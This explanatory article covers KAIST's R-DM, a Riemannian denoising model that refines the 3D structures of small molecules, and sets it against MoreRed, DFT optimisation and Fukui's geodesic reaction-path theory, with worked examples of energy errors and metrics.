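# R-DM, KAIST's Riemannian denoising model for molecular structures

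## What did KAIST announce, and what problem does R-DM solve?

R-DM, the Riemannian denoising model, is an AI model that corrects the three-dimensional structures of small molecules. It starts with a rough arrangement of a molecule's atoms and moves the atoms in small steps towards the stable arrangement that a quantum-chemical calculation would find. Jeheon Woo, Seonghwan Kim, Jun Hyeong Kim and Woo Youn Kim developed it in the chemistry department of KAIST, a science and technology university in Daejeon, South Korea. The university announced it on 10 February 2026.

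KAIST's announcement, *AI that Understands Chemical Principles* (2026), credited R-DM with up to 20 times the accuracy of existing AI models and with errors "nearly indistinguishable" from precise quantum-mechanical calculation. It named uses in new drugs, battery materials and catalysts, and in quickly predicting reaction paths in chemical accidents. Part of the funding came from a Korean programme for predicting and preventing such accidents. Woo Youn Kim, who leads the group, called R-DM "the first case where artificial intelligence has understood the basic principles of chemistry". The Korean press repeated the claims and sometimes exaggerated them. Asia Business Daily's *KAIST Revolutionizes Molecular Design with Physics-Learning AI* gives the figure as "more than 20 times" and calls the model the "Riemann Diffusion Model".

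The research is much older than the publicity. Woo, Kim and colleagues (2024) introduced the method as R-DSM in *Riemannian Denoising Score Matching for Molecular Structure Optimization with Accurate Energy*, posted to the preprint server arXiv on 29 November 2024. A 2025 preprint on Research Square kept the name R-DSM but changed "Accurate Energy" in the title to "Chemical Accuracy". By the time *Nature Computational Science* published the paper on 2 January 2026, the method was called R-DM and the title was *Riemannian Denoising Model for Molecular Structure Optimization with Chemical Accuracy*. On 19 January, the team replaced the arXiv text with a revised version under the journal title.

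The headline results did not change in those fourteen months, and the errors on QM9, the team's main test set, are identical in the November 2024 and revised texts. The revision adds another dataset, QM7-X, and a direct comparison on it with another group's AI model. The claims in the revised abstract are also more modest than those in the press release: an energy error below 1 kilocalorie per mole and an advantage over conventional denoising models, with no mention of the factor of 20.

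### Molecules on an energy landscape

Computational chemists describe a molecule's structure as a list of positions, with three coordinates for each atom, so a molecule of *N* atoms has 3*N* numbers. Moving or rotating the whole molecule doesn't change its structure, so only 3*N* − 6 numbers are needed to describe it (3*N* − 5 if all the atoms lie on a line). Water, with three atoms, needs three numbers: the lengths of its two O–H bonds and the angle between them. Ethanol, with nine atoms, needs 21.

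Each arrangement has an energy. The function that gives the energy for every possible set of positions is the potential energy surface, and the usual picture of it, which KAIST's release also uses, is a landscape of hills and valleys. The force on an atom is the downhill slope of that landscape:

$$\mathbf{F}_i = -\frac{\partial E}{\partial \mathbf{x}_i}$$

where $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the position of atom *i*. An equilibrium structure is the bottom of a valley. All the forces vanish there, and any small displacement raises the energy. (The second condition is necessary because forces also vanish on the passes between valleys, where a molecule is halfway through changing into something else.)

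Most molecules have more than one stable shape, or conformer, each at a local minimum of energy. Butane, a chain of four carbon atoms with hydrogens attached, can be stretched out or twisted about its middle bond so that its ends are closer together. Both conformers have the same bonds, but the twisted one is a little under 1 kcal/mol higher in energy.

R-DM moves a structure to the bottom of the energy valley in which it starts, although KAIST's announcement describes it as moving towards the valleys with the lowest energy. In training, Woo and colleagues disturb known equilibrium structures, but only enough that each stays in its own valley, and teach the network to restore them. Given a rough model of twisted butane, R-DM should therefore produce a precise model of twisted butane, even though the stretched form is more stable. Searching among the valleys requires other software.

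The exact bottom matters mainly because other calculations start from it. *GeoTMI*, an earlier project by Kim, Woo and colleagues in the same KAIST group, describes calculating a quantum-chemical property in two steps, the first of which is to obtain the geometry. An error in the geometry then carries over into the next step. In one of the R-DM team's tests, a fast classical method produced 50 conformers for each of 30 small molecules. The average energy of each set was off by a mean of 6.2 kcal/mol. The average gap between the highest filled and lowest empty electron levels, a rough guide to how a molecule reacts and absorbs light, was off by 0.32 electronvolts. Some of that error comes from having the wrong mix of conformers rather than from bad geometry.

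### Two ways to measure an error

Chemists quote energies in kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), that is, per 6 × 10²³ molecules. Breaking an ordinary carbon–carbon bond takes somewhere around 85 kcal/mol, so 1 kcal/mol sounds like a rounding error. It isn't one, because the populations of two competing states depend exponentially on the energy difference between them:

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \exp\left(\frac{E_2 - E_1}{RT}\right)$$

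At room temperature, *RT* is about 0.6 kcal/mol, so an error of 1 kcal/mol in the energy difference changes the predicted ratio by a factor of about five. Chemists customarily say a prediction has "chemical accuracy" if its energy error is below 1 kcal/mol.

For R-DM the energy error compares two structures of the same molecule, the predicted one $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and the reference $\mathbf{x}$:

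$$|\Delta E| = |E(\mathbf{x}) - E(\hat{\mathbf{x}})|$$

The same quantum-chemical method provides both energies and the reference structure, so |Δ*E*| measures agreement with that method. Even if |Δ*E*| were zero, the method's disagreement with experiment would remain. The reference structure is at the bottom of an energy valley, so a slightly wrong structure always has a higher energy. A predicted structure can have a lower energy only if it lies in a different, deeper valley.

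The other common measure ignores energy. The root mean square deviation, or RMSD, takes the two structures, lays one over the other as closely as possible, and averages the remaining distances between matching atoms:

$$\text{RMSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|\mathbf{x}_i - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_i\|^2}$$

The result is in ångströms (Å). One ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon–carbon single bond is about 1.5 Å long.

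A structure can have a small RMSD but a large energy error. Ethane, for example, has two carbon atoms with three hydrogens each. If its halves are pulled apart until the bond between the carbons is 0.1 Å too long, every atom is 0.05 Å from its correct position once the structures are aligned, so the RMSD is 0.05 Å. A stretched bond behaves much like a spring, with energy $\tfrac{1}{2}k(\Delta r)^2$. A typical *k* for this bond is 620 kcal/mol per square ångström, so the stretch raises the energy by 3.1 kcal/mol.

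Twisting one half of the molecule against the other, without changing the bond length, also produces an RMSD of 0.05 Å after a turn of about 6.5 degrees. The twist raises the energy by $\tfrac{V}{2}(1-\cos 3\varphi)$, where $\varphi$ is the angle of the turn and *V*, the height of the barrier to rotation, is about 2.9 kcal/mol. The increase is 0.08 kcal/mol. The two structures have the same RMSD, but their energy errors differ nearly fortyfold, and only the twisted one is within chemical accuracy.

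Larger molecules have many stiff bonds and many loose ones, and a single RMSD combines the errors in all of them. Woo and colleagues give this as the reason for the project. They concluded that energy should be the measure of a structure's accuracy.

### The usual procedure and its cost

The standard way to find an equilibrium structure is geometry optimisation, also called relaxation. Kahouli, Hessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Molecular relaxation by reverse diffusion with time step prediction*, the work behind the outside AI model in R-DM's tests, define it as finding the equilibrium state of a non-equilibrium structure. It is a loop:

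1. A program builds a starting structure, typically with a force field. A common choice is MMFF, the Merck molecular force field, a formula from the 1990s that adds up separate energies for stretched bonds, bent angles, twists, and attraction or repulsion between atoms further apart. It has no electrons in it and no neural network, and for a small molecule it takes a fraction of a second.
2. A quantum-chemical program holds the atoms still and computes the energy and the force on each atom, usually with density functional theory (DFT).
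3. An optimiser moves the atoms. It uses the forces together with an estimate of how the landscape curves, so that it can take long steps along flat directions and short ones along steep directions.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the forces and the last movement are both close to zero.

MMFF structures are fairly close to DFT ones. QM9 holds about 133,000 small organic molecules with up to nine atoms other than hydrogen, all with DFT structures. On the team's test set of 10,000 of these molecules, the MMFF structures have a median RMSD of 0.137 Å from the DFT ones. Their energies are less accurate, with a median error of 4.2 kcal/mol and a mean of 7.4. These figures overstate how good a starting point MMFF provides, because the MMFF structures came from relaxing the finished DFT structures and so began near the right energy minimum. A chemist building a new molecule from scratch has no DFT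 structure to start from.

DFT does the rest of the refinement, and step 2 takes nearly all the computation. DFT calculates a molecule's energy from the density of its electrons, but that density is not known in advance because the electrons move in an electric field they help create. The program has to guess a density, compute the field, solve for the electrons' states in that field, get a new density from those states, and repeat until the density stops changing. Chemists call this the self-consistent field (SCF) procedure. This loop runs inside the one that moves the atoms, and it starts again every time they move.

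Woo and colleagues measured how long this takes by running full DFT optimisations on 1,000 randomly chosen QM9 molecules. They report averages for the 964 that reached the same final structure from the MMFF start and the R-DM start. From the MMFF start, a molecule needed on average 9.1 rounds of calculating forces and moving atoms, which contained 95.4 SCF cycles in total and took 1,200 seconds on four processor cores. These molecules are smaller than most drugs, yet optimising a million of them at that rate would occupy the same four cores for 38 years.

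Computing time also rises steeply with the size of the molecule. For B3LYP, the variety of DFT behind QM9, the textbook estimate is that it grows with the fourth power of the number of mathematical functions that describe the electrons, although modern programs do better than that on large molecules. The R-DM team says it tested mainly on small molecules because quantum-chemical calculations are computationally demanding.

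### Where R-DM fits in

R-DM goes between the first step and the second. It takes the MMFF structure, or another reasonable guess, and returns one much closer to the DFT minimum without running DFT. A chemist can then use that structure directly or refine it with DFT, which in the team's test took about half as long as starting from the MMFF structure.

The user supplies a molecule's elements and, in the standard version, a list of which atoms bond to which. R-DM only adjusts the positions of the atoms. KAIST presents the work as "molecular design", which most chemists would take to mean choosing what to make, but R-DM does not choose or invent molecules.

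At each step, R-DM's network produces a direction and a distance for every atom, but it does not output an energy. The team calculated the energy errors it reports by running a separate DFT calculation on each finished structure, with the atoms held fixed. A chemist who wants to know which of two conformers is more stable can therefore use R-DM to get better structures for both, but still needs another method, such as a single DFT calculation on each, to rank them.

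## How do denoising models find a stable structure, and where do they go wrong?

A denoising model is a neural network that moves randomly disturbed data back towards its clean form. Many image generators work this way. For molecules, the clean data are equilibrium structures. Training needs no other data, because a computer can make the disturbed versions from these.

It does so by adding a random displacement to every coordinate of a known equilibrium structure $\mathbf{x}$:

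$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{x} + \sigma\boldsymbol{\xi}, \qquad \boldsymbol{\xi} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{0}, \mathbf{I})$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ is a list of 3*N* independent random numbers from a bell curve (a Gaussian) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the size of the disturbance. If σ is 0.1 Å, about two thirds of the coordinates move by less than 0.1 Å. The network receives the disturbed structure and outputs an arrow for each atom, written together as $\mathbf{f}_\theta(\tilde{\mathbf{x}})$. The correct answer is $\mathbf{x} - \tilde{\mathbf{x}}$, the displacement that would undo the noise. Training adjusts the network to make the average squared error small:

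$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\mathbf{f}_\theta(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}) - (\mathbf{x} - \tilde{\mathbf{x}})\big\|^2$$

When a chemist uses the model, the clean structure is unknown and the arrows are only estimates. A badly disturbed structure could have come from several clean ones. The output with the smallest squared error is the average of the arrows to all of them, and that average may not lead to any of them. So the program moves the atoms part of the way, runs the network again on the new structure, and repeats. Geometry optimisation uses the same loop, with DFT in place of the neural network.

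### Score matching, flow matching and forces

There are two common ways to describe what the network learns. In score matching, it learns the score, which is the direction in which the probability of a structure rises fastest. For Gaussian noise the score is

$$\nabla_{\tilde{\mathbf{x}}} \log q_\sigma(\tilde{\mathbf{x}} \mid \mathbf{x}) = \frac{\mathbf{x} - \tilde{\mathbf{x}}}{\sigma^2}$$

A program that follows the score usually adds a little fresh noise at each step. Flow matching has no fresh noise. It draws a path from the clean structure to the noisy one, $\mathbf{x}_t = \mathbf{x} + t\,\sigma_{\max}\boldsymbol{\xi}$ with *t* running from 0 to 1, and the network learns the velocity along it:

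$$\frac{d\mathbf{x}_t}{dt} = \frac{\mathbf{x}_t - \mathbf{x}}{t}$$

Running the motion backwards from *t* = 1 to *t* = 0 removes the noise. Both formulas contain the arrow between the noisy structure and the clean one and differ only in its sign and scale.

The arrows resemble forces for a reason that comes from statistical physics. At temperature *T*, a molecule takes up each arrangement with a probability proportional to $\exp(-E/k_BT)$, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. Taking the logarithm and then the slope gives

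$$\nabla \log p(\mathbf{x}) = -\frac{\nabla E(\mathbf{x})}{k_B T} = \frac{\mathbf{F}(\mathbf{x})}{k_B T}$$

The score of the true distribution is therefore the physical force, up to a constant. A denoising model never sees the true distribution, though, only the bottoms of its valleys. Zaidi, Schaarschmidt and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-training via Denoising for Molecular Property Prediction*, showed what it learns instead. They replaced the true distribution with a sum of identical Gaussians, one centred on each known equilibrium structure, and proved that denoising learns the force field of this substitute. Close to any one structure, the substitute has the energy

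$$\tilde{E}(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}) = \frac{k_B T}{2\sigma^2}\,\|\tilde{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}\|^2 + \text{constant}$$

This is a perfectly round bowl. Its lowest point is in the right place, but its sides are equally steep in every direction, which is not true of a real molecule.

The substitute is still close enough to be useful. Zaidi and colleagues trained a network to denoise 3.4 million equilibrium structures, then retrained it to predict the properties of QM9 molecules. The retrained network set records on 10 of the 12 properties.

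### From making conformers to relaxing them

Denoising was first used in this field to generate conformers from scratch. ConfGF, a 2021 model by Chence Shi and colleagues, learned a score for each distance between atoms and converted the scores into movements of the atoms.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *GeoDiff* that adding noise to each distance separately, as ConfGF does, produces sets of distances that no molecule can have. For example, three atoms cannot be 1, 1 and 3 Å apart, and no distance can be negative. ConfGF therefore trained on inputs unlike the ones it later ran on. GeoDiff instead adds noise to the Cartesian coordinates, which always describe some arrangement of atoms. It adds enough to erase the molecule's structure completely, and generates conformers from a random cloud of atoms and a list of bonds. Xu and colleagues also found that an ordinary diffusion model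 did badly at this task because a molecule has no natural orientation, so they designed the network so that the arrows it predicts turn with the molecule.

Torsional diffusion, which Bowen Jing and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds noise only to the angles of rotation about bonds. It takes bond lengths and bond angles from standard software and leaves them unchanged, so it can neither distort nor correct them. The KAIST group's earlier model, TSDiff (2024), generates transition states, the passes between energy valleys, from diagrams of which atoms are bonded.

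These generators can produce any plausible structure, but relaxation has to start from a particular structure and end in the same energy basin. The Berlin group's model, MoreRed, was meant to do this.

### MoreRed

A diffusion model normally needs the noise level of its input, which the program supplies as a time step. In MoreRed, this step runs from 0 for a clean structure to 1,000 for pure noise. A generator always starts from pure noise, so its starting step is known. The right starting step for a rough structure from a force field is unknown. If the program starts at the wrong step, the network predicts inaccurate moves and the program makes the wrong number of them.

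*Molecular relaxation by reverse diffusion with time step prediction* describes MoreRed, which estimates the time step with a neural network. One noisy sample is enough to estimate the noise level $\sigma$ because a molecule has many coordinates. The length of a Gaussian displacement with *D* coordinates is close to $\sigma\sqrt{D}$, with a relative spread of only about $1/\sqrt{2D}$. For a molecule of 14 atoms, which has 42 coordinates, the spread is about 11%. So if a network can roughly locate the clean structure, the distance to it gives the noise level. The estimate gets worse at high noise, where noisy versions of different molecules overlap.

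The Berlin group built three versions. MoreRed-ITP estimates the time step once and then counts down by one at each move. Small errors accumulate, and the countdown can reach zero before the molecule reaches its equilibrium structure. MoreRed-AS makes a new estimate before every move, so the step can go up as well as down, and it stops when the estimate reaches zero. MoreRed-JT works the same way but uses one network for both the time step and the arrows instead of two. The group recommends MoreRed-JT, and R-DM's developers chose it for comparison.

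The step estimates still track the distance from equilibrium when the distortions are unlike the training noise. On 10,000 structures distorted along their natural vibrations, the correlation between the estimated step and the RMSD from equilibrium was 0.85 for MoreRed-JT and 0.73 for the separate network.

The group says that MoreRed learns a "pseudo" potential energy surface, defined at each time step as

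$$\tilde{E}_t(\mathbf{x}) = -\log q_t(\mathbf{x})$$

where $q_t$ is the distribution of structures after *t* steps of noise. At low noise this is the landscape of round bowls described above. It is much simpler than the physical surface, and learning it takes much less data. The group's dataset, QM7-X, has about 42,000 equilibrium structures of molecules with up to seven atoms other than hydrogen, and 100 distorted versions of each, with DFT energies and forces. A machine-learned force field, a neural network that predicts energies and forces for an optimiser to follow downhill, needs the distorted structures and their labels. MoreRed used only the equilibrium structures, without labels. It trained in about a day and a half, and a force field with the same type of network took more than seven days on the same type of processor.

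### How well MoreRed relaxes molecules

To test the models, the Berlin group held back 6,504 equilibrium structures and took three distorted versions of each: the least distorted, the most distorted and one from the middle. It relaxed these nearly 20,000 structures with MoreRed, MMFF, GFN2-xTB (a simplified quantum-chemical method with fitted parameters) and the machine-learned force field. A run counted as a failure if the structure ended no closer to the reference than it had started. Some of the failed structures fell apart, and others settled in a different energy minimum.

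MoreRed-AS and MoreRed-JT came closest to the reference structures, with median RMSDs of 0.05 and 0.06 Å. MoreRed-ITP had a median of 0.12 Å, slightly worse than the machine-learned force field and GFN2-xTB, but almost never failed. All three versions failed less often than the other methods.

The group then repeated the test on about 6,500 structures that it had disturbed with Gaussian noise.

| Method | Failures on vibrational distortions | Failures on Gaussian noise | DFT energy of relaxed structures, against the references |
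|---|---|---|---|
| MMFF | over 40% | 99.6% | mostly much higher |
| GFN2-xTB | over 20% | more than twice as many | lower |
| Machine-learned force field | over 20% | almost 90% | mostly lower, and lower than GFN2-xTB |
| MoreRed-JT | fewer than the three above | more than on vibrational distortions | within 1 kcal/mol above for most |

The test on Gaussian noise heavily favours MoreRed, which was trained on this noise. The test still shows that a force field can fail badly on inputs unlike its training data. In one example, the machine-learned force field left the molecule in disconnected pieces.

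The failure rates on ordinary distortions are also hard to interpret because QM7-X's equilibrium structures come from a faster method than the DFT used for its energies and forces. Under DFT, the typical force on these structures is above 5 kcal/mol per ångström, so they aren't at equilibrium. A force field that correctly follows the DFT forces therefore moves molecules away from the reference structures, which increases the RMSD. MoreRed was trained on structures from the faster method, so it returns molecules to them.

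A denoising model reproduces the kind of minimum it trained on, and it can be no better than the method that supplied those minima. The group's DFT energies for 100 random test cases support this. The force field and GFN2-xTB, which had higher failure rates, reached lower energies than the references. When the group relaxed the reference structures with the force field and retrained MoreRed on the results, MoreRed also reached much lower energies, and its RMSDs from the original references rose.

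Most of MoreRed-JT's structures were less than 1 kcal/mol above the references, which the group counts as chemical accuracy. The first version of the R-DM paper, from November 2024, was therefore too sweeping in saying that existing denoising models had not reached this accuracy, even though MoreRed's result rests on only 100 cases and on reference structures that were not DFT minima.

MoreRed-AS had the smallest median RMSD ratio of all the methods but higher energies than MoreRed-JT. The group attributes this to MoreRed-AS making interatomic distances slightly too short, which barely affects the RMSD but raises the energy a lot.

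MoreRed is slower than the force fields when it relaxes molecules one at a time. MoreRed-JT averaged 489 steps, or about 15 seconds per molecule, while the machine-learned force field averaged 122 steps and 2.4 seconds. MMFF took 0.02 seconds. Batching cuts the time, and the group puts MoreRed's worst case at 0.39 seconds per molecule when it processes 128 at once.

### Noise that ignores bonds

R-DM's developers attribute the energy errors of denoising models to the round bowl, which is equally steep in every direction. In real molecules, as in the ethane example, energy rises steeply when a bond stretches but only gradually when part of the molecule rotates around it. Cartesian noise pushes atoms equally in all directions, so it stretches or breaks bonds as readily as it rotates parts of the molecule around them.

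If σ is 0.1 Å, a common choice, the length of a bond typically changes by about 0.14 Å, because the atoms at both ends move. With the spring constant *k* for ethane's carbon–carbon bond, this raises the energy by an average of $k\sigma^2$, or 6.2 kcal/mol, per bond. A typical QM9 molecule has about 18 atoms and so at least 17 bonds, most of them about as stiff or stiffer. By this rough estimate, the noise adds around 100 kcal/mol in total, more than it takes to break a carbon–carbon bond. By comparison, the MMFF structures that the model is supposed to correct are off by a median of 4.2 kcal/mol.

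Less noise reduces this problem, but the training loss has a similar one. Like the RMSD, it counts an error along a bond the same as an equal error in a rotation, so the network can reach a low loss and still leave many bonds slightly too long or too short.

The arrows can also point the wrong way, because they lead straight to the clean structure, while atoms in a rotating group have to move along arcs. If a methyl group rotates by 60 degrees but its three hydrogens move in straight lines, each carbon–hydrogen bond is about 0.13 Å too short at the halfway point, which raises the energy by roughly 5 kcal/mol per bond. Woo and colleagues saw this effect in QM9 molecules, whose energy rose sharply as they were moved in straight lines from their MMFF structures to their DFT structures.

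In *Learning 3D Anisotropic Noise Distributions Improves Molecular Force Field Modeling*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2025) also object that standard denoising ignores the stiffness of bonds and gives every atom the same amount of noise, whether it is in a rigid benzene ring or a floppy chain. Earlier models had partly addressed this by varying the amount of noise from atom to atom or by disturbing bonds and rotation angles by fixed amounts. In their model, AniDS, a second network chooses the amount and direction of noise for each atom and learns to reduce it along bonds. AniDS predicted forces better than earlier methods by an average of 8.9% on a benchmark of small molecules and 6.2% on one of catalyst surfaces. These gains are modest and come from a different task than relaxation, but they support the idea that the shape of the noise matters.

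To test the noise directly, Woo and colleagues compared three sets of 1,000 structures of QM9 molecules: MMFF structures, DFT structures with Cartesian noise, and DFT structures with noise that follows R-DM's measure of distance, which gives most weight to atoms that are close together. They chose the noise levels to give RMSDs similar to those of the MMFF structures, without considering energy. R-DM's noise raised the energy about as much as the errors in MMFF structures do, and like those errors, it mainly changed bond angles and rotation angles. Cartesian noise raised the energy far more and often broke bonds or formed new ones.

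For 23 of the Cartesian structures, the DFT calculation did not converge on an electron density and so gave no energy. The team thinks broken and newly formed bonds were the likely cause. It left these structures out of the comparison. They were probably among the most badly damaged, so the published energies understate the damage from Cartesian noise.

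## How does R-DM measure distance so that it follows energy?

R-DM's noise does less damage than Cartesian noise because the model measures distance differently. In R-DM, stretching a bond takes a molecule a long way from its starting structure, while rotating a methyl group takes it only a short way, even if the atoms move equally far. The model uses Riemannian geometry, which describes spaces where the length of a step depends on its starting point and direction.

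A flat map of the world is an everyday case. One degree of latitude is about 111 km everywhere, but one degree of longitude shrinks from 111 km at the equator to 56 km at 60° north. The rule for turning a small step on the map into a real distance is

$$ds^2 = R^2\,d\varphi^2 + R^2\cos^2\!\varphi\;d\lambda^2$$

where *R* is the Earth's radius, $\varphi$ the latitude and $\lambda$ the longitude. A rule like this is a Riemannian metric, and the shortest path under it is a geodesic. Oslo and Anchorage are both close to 60° north. The nearly straight line between them on the map, along that latitude, is about 8,800 km long. The geodesic passes close to the North Pole and is about 6,400 km long, although on the map it looks like a huge detour.

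For a molecule, the position on the map is the list $\mathbf{x}$ of 3*N* atomic coordinates, and the metric is a 3*N* × 3*N* matrix $g$ that can differ from one structure to the next:

$$ds^2 = d\mathbf{x}^\top g(\mathbf{x})\,d\mathbf{x}$$

In ordinary Cartesian space, $g$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so movements of the same size count equally. In R-DM, $g$ must give more weight to movements that require more energy.

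### Building the metric from interatomic distances

For each pair of atoms, Woo and colleagues divide the distance $\ell$ by the sum of the two covalent radii, which is roughly the length of a single bond between them. They then convert the ratio *r* into a q-coordinate:

$$q = e^{-\alpha(r-1)} + \frac{\beta}{r}, \qquad r = \frac{\ell}{R_i + R_j}, \qquad \alpha = 1.7,\ \beta = 0.01$$

Nearly all of the change in *q* comes from the exponential term. For two carbon atoms, this term falls by almost two thirds with every extra 0.9 Å of distance, so *q* changes quickly when the atoms are close and hardly at all when they are far apart. The second term keeps *q* from going completely flat at long range, but it contributes more to the slope than the exponential term only beyond about 9.4 Å.

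An 18-atom molecule has 153 q-coordinates, one for each pair of atoms, though 48 numbers are enough to fix its structure. Most lists of 153 values don't describe a possible molecule, which is the problem the GeoDiff paper found with adding noise to distances separately. R-DM avoids this problem by always moving atoms and using the q-coordinates only to measure how far they have moved.

The measurement uses a matrix **J** with one row for each pair and one column for each atomic coordinate. Its entries are the rates at which the q-coordinates change as the atoms move. A small movement $d\mathbf{x}$ changes the q-coordinates by $\mathbf{J}\,d\mathbf{x}$, and Pythagoras's theorem gives the length of that change:

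$$ds^2 = \|\mathbf{J}\,d\mathbf{x}\|^2 = d\mathbf{x}^\top \mathbf{J}^\top\mathbf{J}\,d\mathbf{x}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g = \mathbf{J}^\top\mathbf{J}$$

Mathematicians call this a pull-back metric, because it takes ordinary distance in the space of q-coordinates and pulls it back to the space of atomic positions. It amounts to a weighted sum over all pairs of atoms:

$$ds^2 = \sum_{\text{pairs}} \left(\frac{dq}{d\ell}\right)^2 (d\ell)^2$$

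The weight of each distance is the square of the slope of *q*. Carbon has a covalent radius of 0.76 Å, so for two carbon atoms the weights are:

| Distance between two carbon atoms | Where it occurs | Change in *q* per Å | Weight in the metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.54 Å | a single bond | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 2.55 Å | two atoms bonded to the same third atom | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 3.9 Å | the two ends of stretched-out butane | 0.08 | 0.006 |

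The same small change in distance therefore counts nearly 10 times as much between two bonded atoms as between two atoms that share a neighbour, and about 190 times as much as between the ends of the chain.

The stretched and twisted ethane molecules have the same RMSD, but their energy errors differ nearly fortyfold. In q-coordinates over all pairs of atoms, the stretched molecule is 0.12 from equilibrium and the twisted one only 0.0015, a nearly eightyfold difference. This gap is larger than the gap in energy error, but the new distance puts the two structures in the right order.

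The formula's weights only roughly match typical spring constants. Bending a chain of three carbons, measured by the distance between the outer two, is about four to six times easier than stretching a bond, but the metric makes it nearly ten times easier. A carbon–carbon double bond is about twice as stiff as a single one, but its weight is 1.6 times as large. That difference comes only from the double bond's shorter length, because the formula has no term for bond type. A carbon–hydrogen bond is about as stiff as a carbon–carbon single bond but gets twice the weight.

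Even rough weights change what a denoising model learns. With Cartesian noise, the model learns the forces of a perfectly round energy bowl around each equilibrium structure. With small amounts of R-DM's noise, the bowl is approximately

$$\tilde{E}(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}) \approx \frac{k_BT}{2\sigma^2}\,s(\tilde{\mathbf{x}},\mathbf{x})^2 + \text{constant}$$

where *s* is the geodesic distance. This bowl is round only when measured by *s*. In ordinary space it is steep in the directions that stretch bonds and shallow in the directions that rotate groups, as a real energy valley is.

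### Fukui's reaction paths

The paper justifies the metric with a theory of reactions that the chemist Kenichi Fukui proposed in 1970. The theory describes a reaction by the path of steepest descent from the transition state, the pass between two energy valleys, to the molecules on either side. Chemists call this path the intrinsic reaction coordinate. The entry *intrinsic reaction coordinate* (2025) in IUPAC's standard dictionary of chemical terms defines it as a minimum-energy path in mass-weighted coordinates, which scale each atom's position by the square root of its mass.

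Quapp and Heidrich (1984), in *Analysis of the concept of minimum energy path*, objected that this path is only a mathematical curve, because a real molecule could follow it only by losing all its kinetic energy after every tiny step. They also showed that the path of steepest descent is the same in any coordinates if the calculation includes the right metric, and that Fukui's mass-weighting produces a slightly different path. Neither point is a serious problem for R-DM, because it only has to reach the bottom of the valley. The first version of the R-DM paper defined its metric in mass-weighted coordinates, while the revised version uses plain Cartesian ones.

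Fukui and Akitomo Tachibana then recast the theory in geometrical terms. *Theoretical Works of Prof. TACHIBANA* lists four joint papers on it from 1978 to 1980. They used a metric in which reaction paths are geodesics. Hait, Estrada Pabón and colleagues (2025), in *Locating Ab Initio Transition States via Approximate Geodesics*, write it as the energy gradient multiplied by itself:

$$g_{\text{Fukui}} = \left(\frac{\partial E}{\partial \mathbf{x}}\right)\left(\frac{\partial E}{\partial \mathbf{x}}\right)^{\!\top}, \qquad ds = \left|\left(\frac{\partial E}{\partial \mathbf{x}}\right)^{\!\top} d\mathbf{x}\right|$$

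Under this metric, the length of a path is the total energy gained and lost along it. It's like measuring a mountain walk only by the metres climbed and descended. The shortest route from one valley to another goes over the lowest pass, and its length is the climb plus the descent. If the energy falls all the way from one structure to another, the length of the path equals the difference in energy between them.

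This link between geodesics and energy depends on the choice of metric. *A Riemannian Framework for Chemical Reaction Dynamics* uses a different metric, and its geodesics are not paths of steepest descent.

Fukui's metric requires quantum-chemical calculations, because it depends on the slope of the energy at every point. Xiaolei Zhu, Keiran Thompson and Todd Martínez found a substitute that takes little computation in *Geodesic interpolation for reaction pathways* (2019). They wanted a reasonable first guess at the path between the starting materials and products of a reaction. Moving every atom in a straight line often pushes atoms into each other, so they invented the q-coordinates and used geodesics under the pull-back metric instead. When atoms come too close, their q-coordinates change a lot, which makes the path long, so the shortest path keeps them apart.

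R-DM uses their formula and both constants unchanged. The formula distinguishes elements only by their covalent radii and uses no energies. *Transferable Learning of Reaction Pathways from Geometric Priors* (Nam, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a way to approximate Fukui's metric without the potential energy. Hait, Martínez and colleagues call the method "Morse-geodesic", after the Morse potential, a standard formula for bond energy that contains a similar exponential.

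### Does the metric match Fukui's?

Woo and colleagues' argument is conditional. If R-DM's metric approximates Fukui's,

$$\mathbf{J}^\top\mathbf{J} \approx \left(\frac{\partial E}{\partial \mathbf{x}}\right)\left(\frac{\partial E}{\partial \mathbf{x}}\right)^{\!\top}$$

then the geodesic distance between two structures in the same energy valley is directly proportional to their difference in energy. The paper doesn't derive the approximation. It assumes it, and then checks whether distance and energy are correlated.

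The approximation cannot strictly hold near an equilibrium structure. All the forces vanish at equilibrium, so Fukui's metric is zero in every direction, but R-DM's weight for a bond is about as large there as anywhere else. The two distances therefore grow differently. Stretching ethane's bond by 0.05 Å raises the energy by 0.8 kcal/mol, and stretching it by 0.1 Å raises it by 3.1 kcal/mol, about four times as much. Fukui's distance equals the energy, so it also quadruples, while R-DM's distance only doubles.

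The two matrices also differ away from equilibrium. At any one structure, Fukui's metric gives length to movement in only one direction, up or down the energy slope, and none to movement along a contour of equal energy. R-DM's metric can give length to all 48 independent directions in an 18-atom molecule. A denoising model needs this because it has to correct errors in every direction.

A better standard of comparison is the curvature of the valley. Near the bottom, the energy is approximately

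$$E(\mathbf{x} + d\mathbf{x}) - E(\mathbf{x}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,d\mathbf{x}^\top \mathbf{H}\,d\mathbf{x}$$

where **H**, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the energy and contains the molecule's spring constants. If $g$ were proportional to **H**, the energy would rise with the square of the geodesic distance and equally in every direction. The first version of the R-DM paper describes almost this situation, with energy contours that form nearly concentric circles around the equilibrium structure in the new space. The comparison with typical spring constants suggests that $g$ resembles **H** to within a factor of about two for bonds and bond angles. For ethane's twist, the match is much worse. The stretch costs nearly 40 times as much energy as the twist, but the square of its distance is about 6,000 times as large.

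Other researchers have treated geodesics under this metric as good starting paths that need correcting. Hait and colleagues start with a geodesic and shorten it under Fukui's metric, using energies from a machine-learned force field. Optimisation from the highest point on the corrected path reached the transition state in 30% fewer steps on average than optimisation from a guess made by a fully quantum-chemical method. Nam and colleagues train a neural network on energies to predict how far the true path departs from a simpler one. When they first trained it without energies to produce short paths in q-coordinates, the training on energies started much closer to the true paths, and the whole process took less computation.

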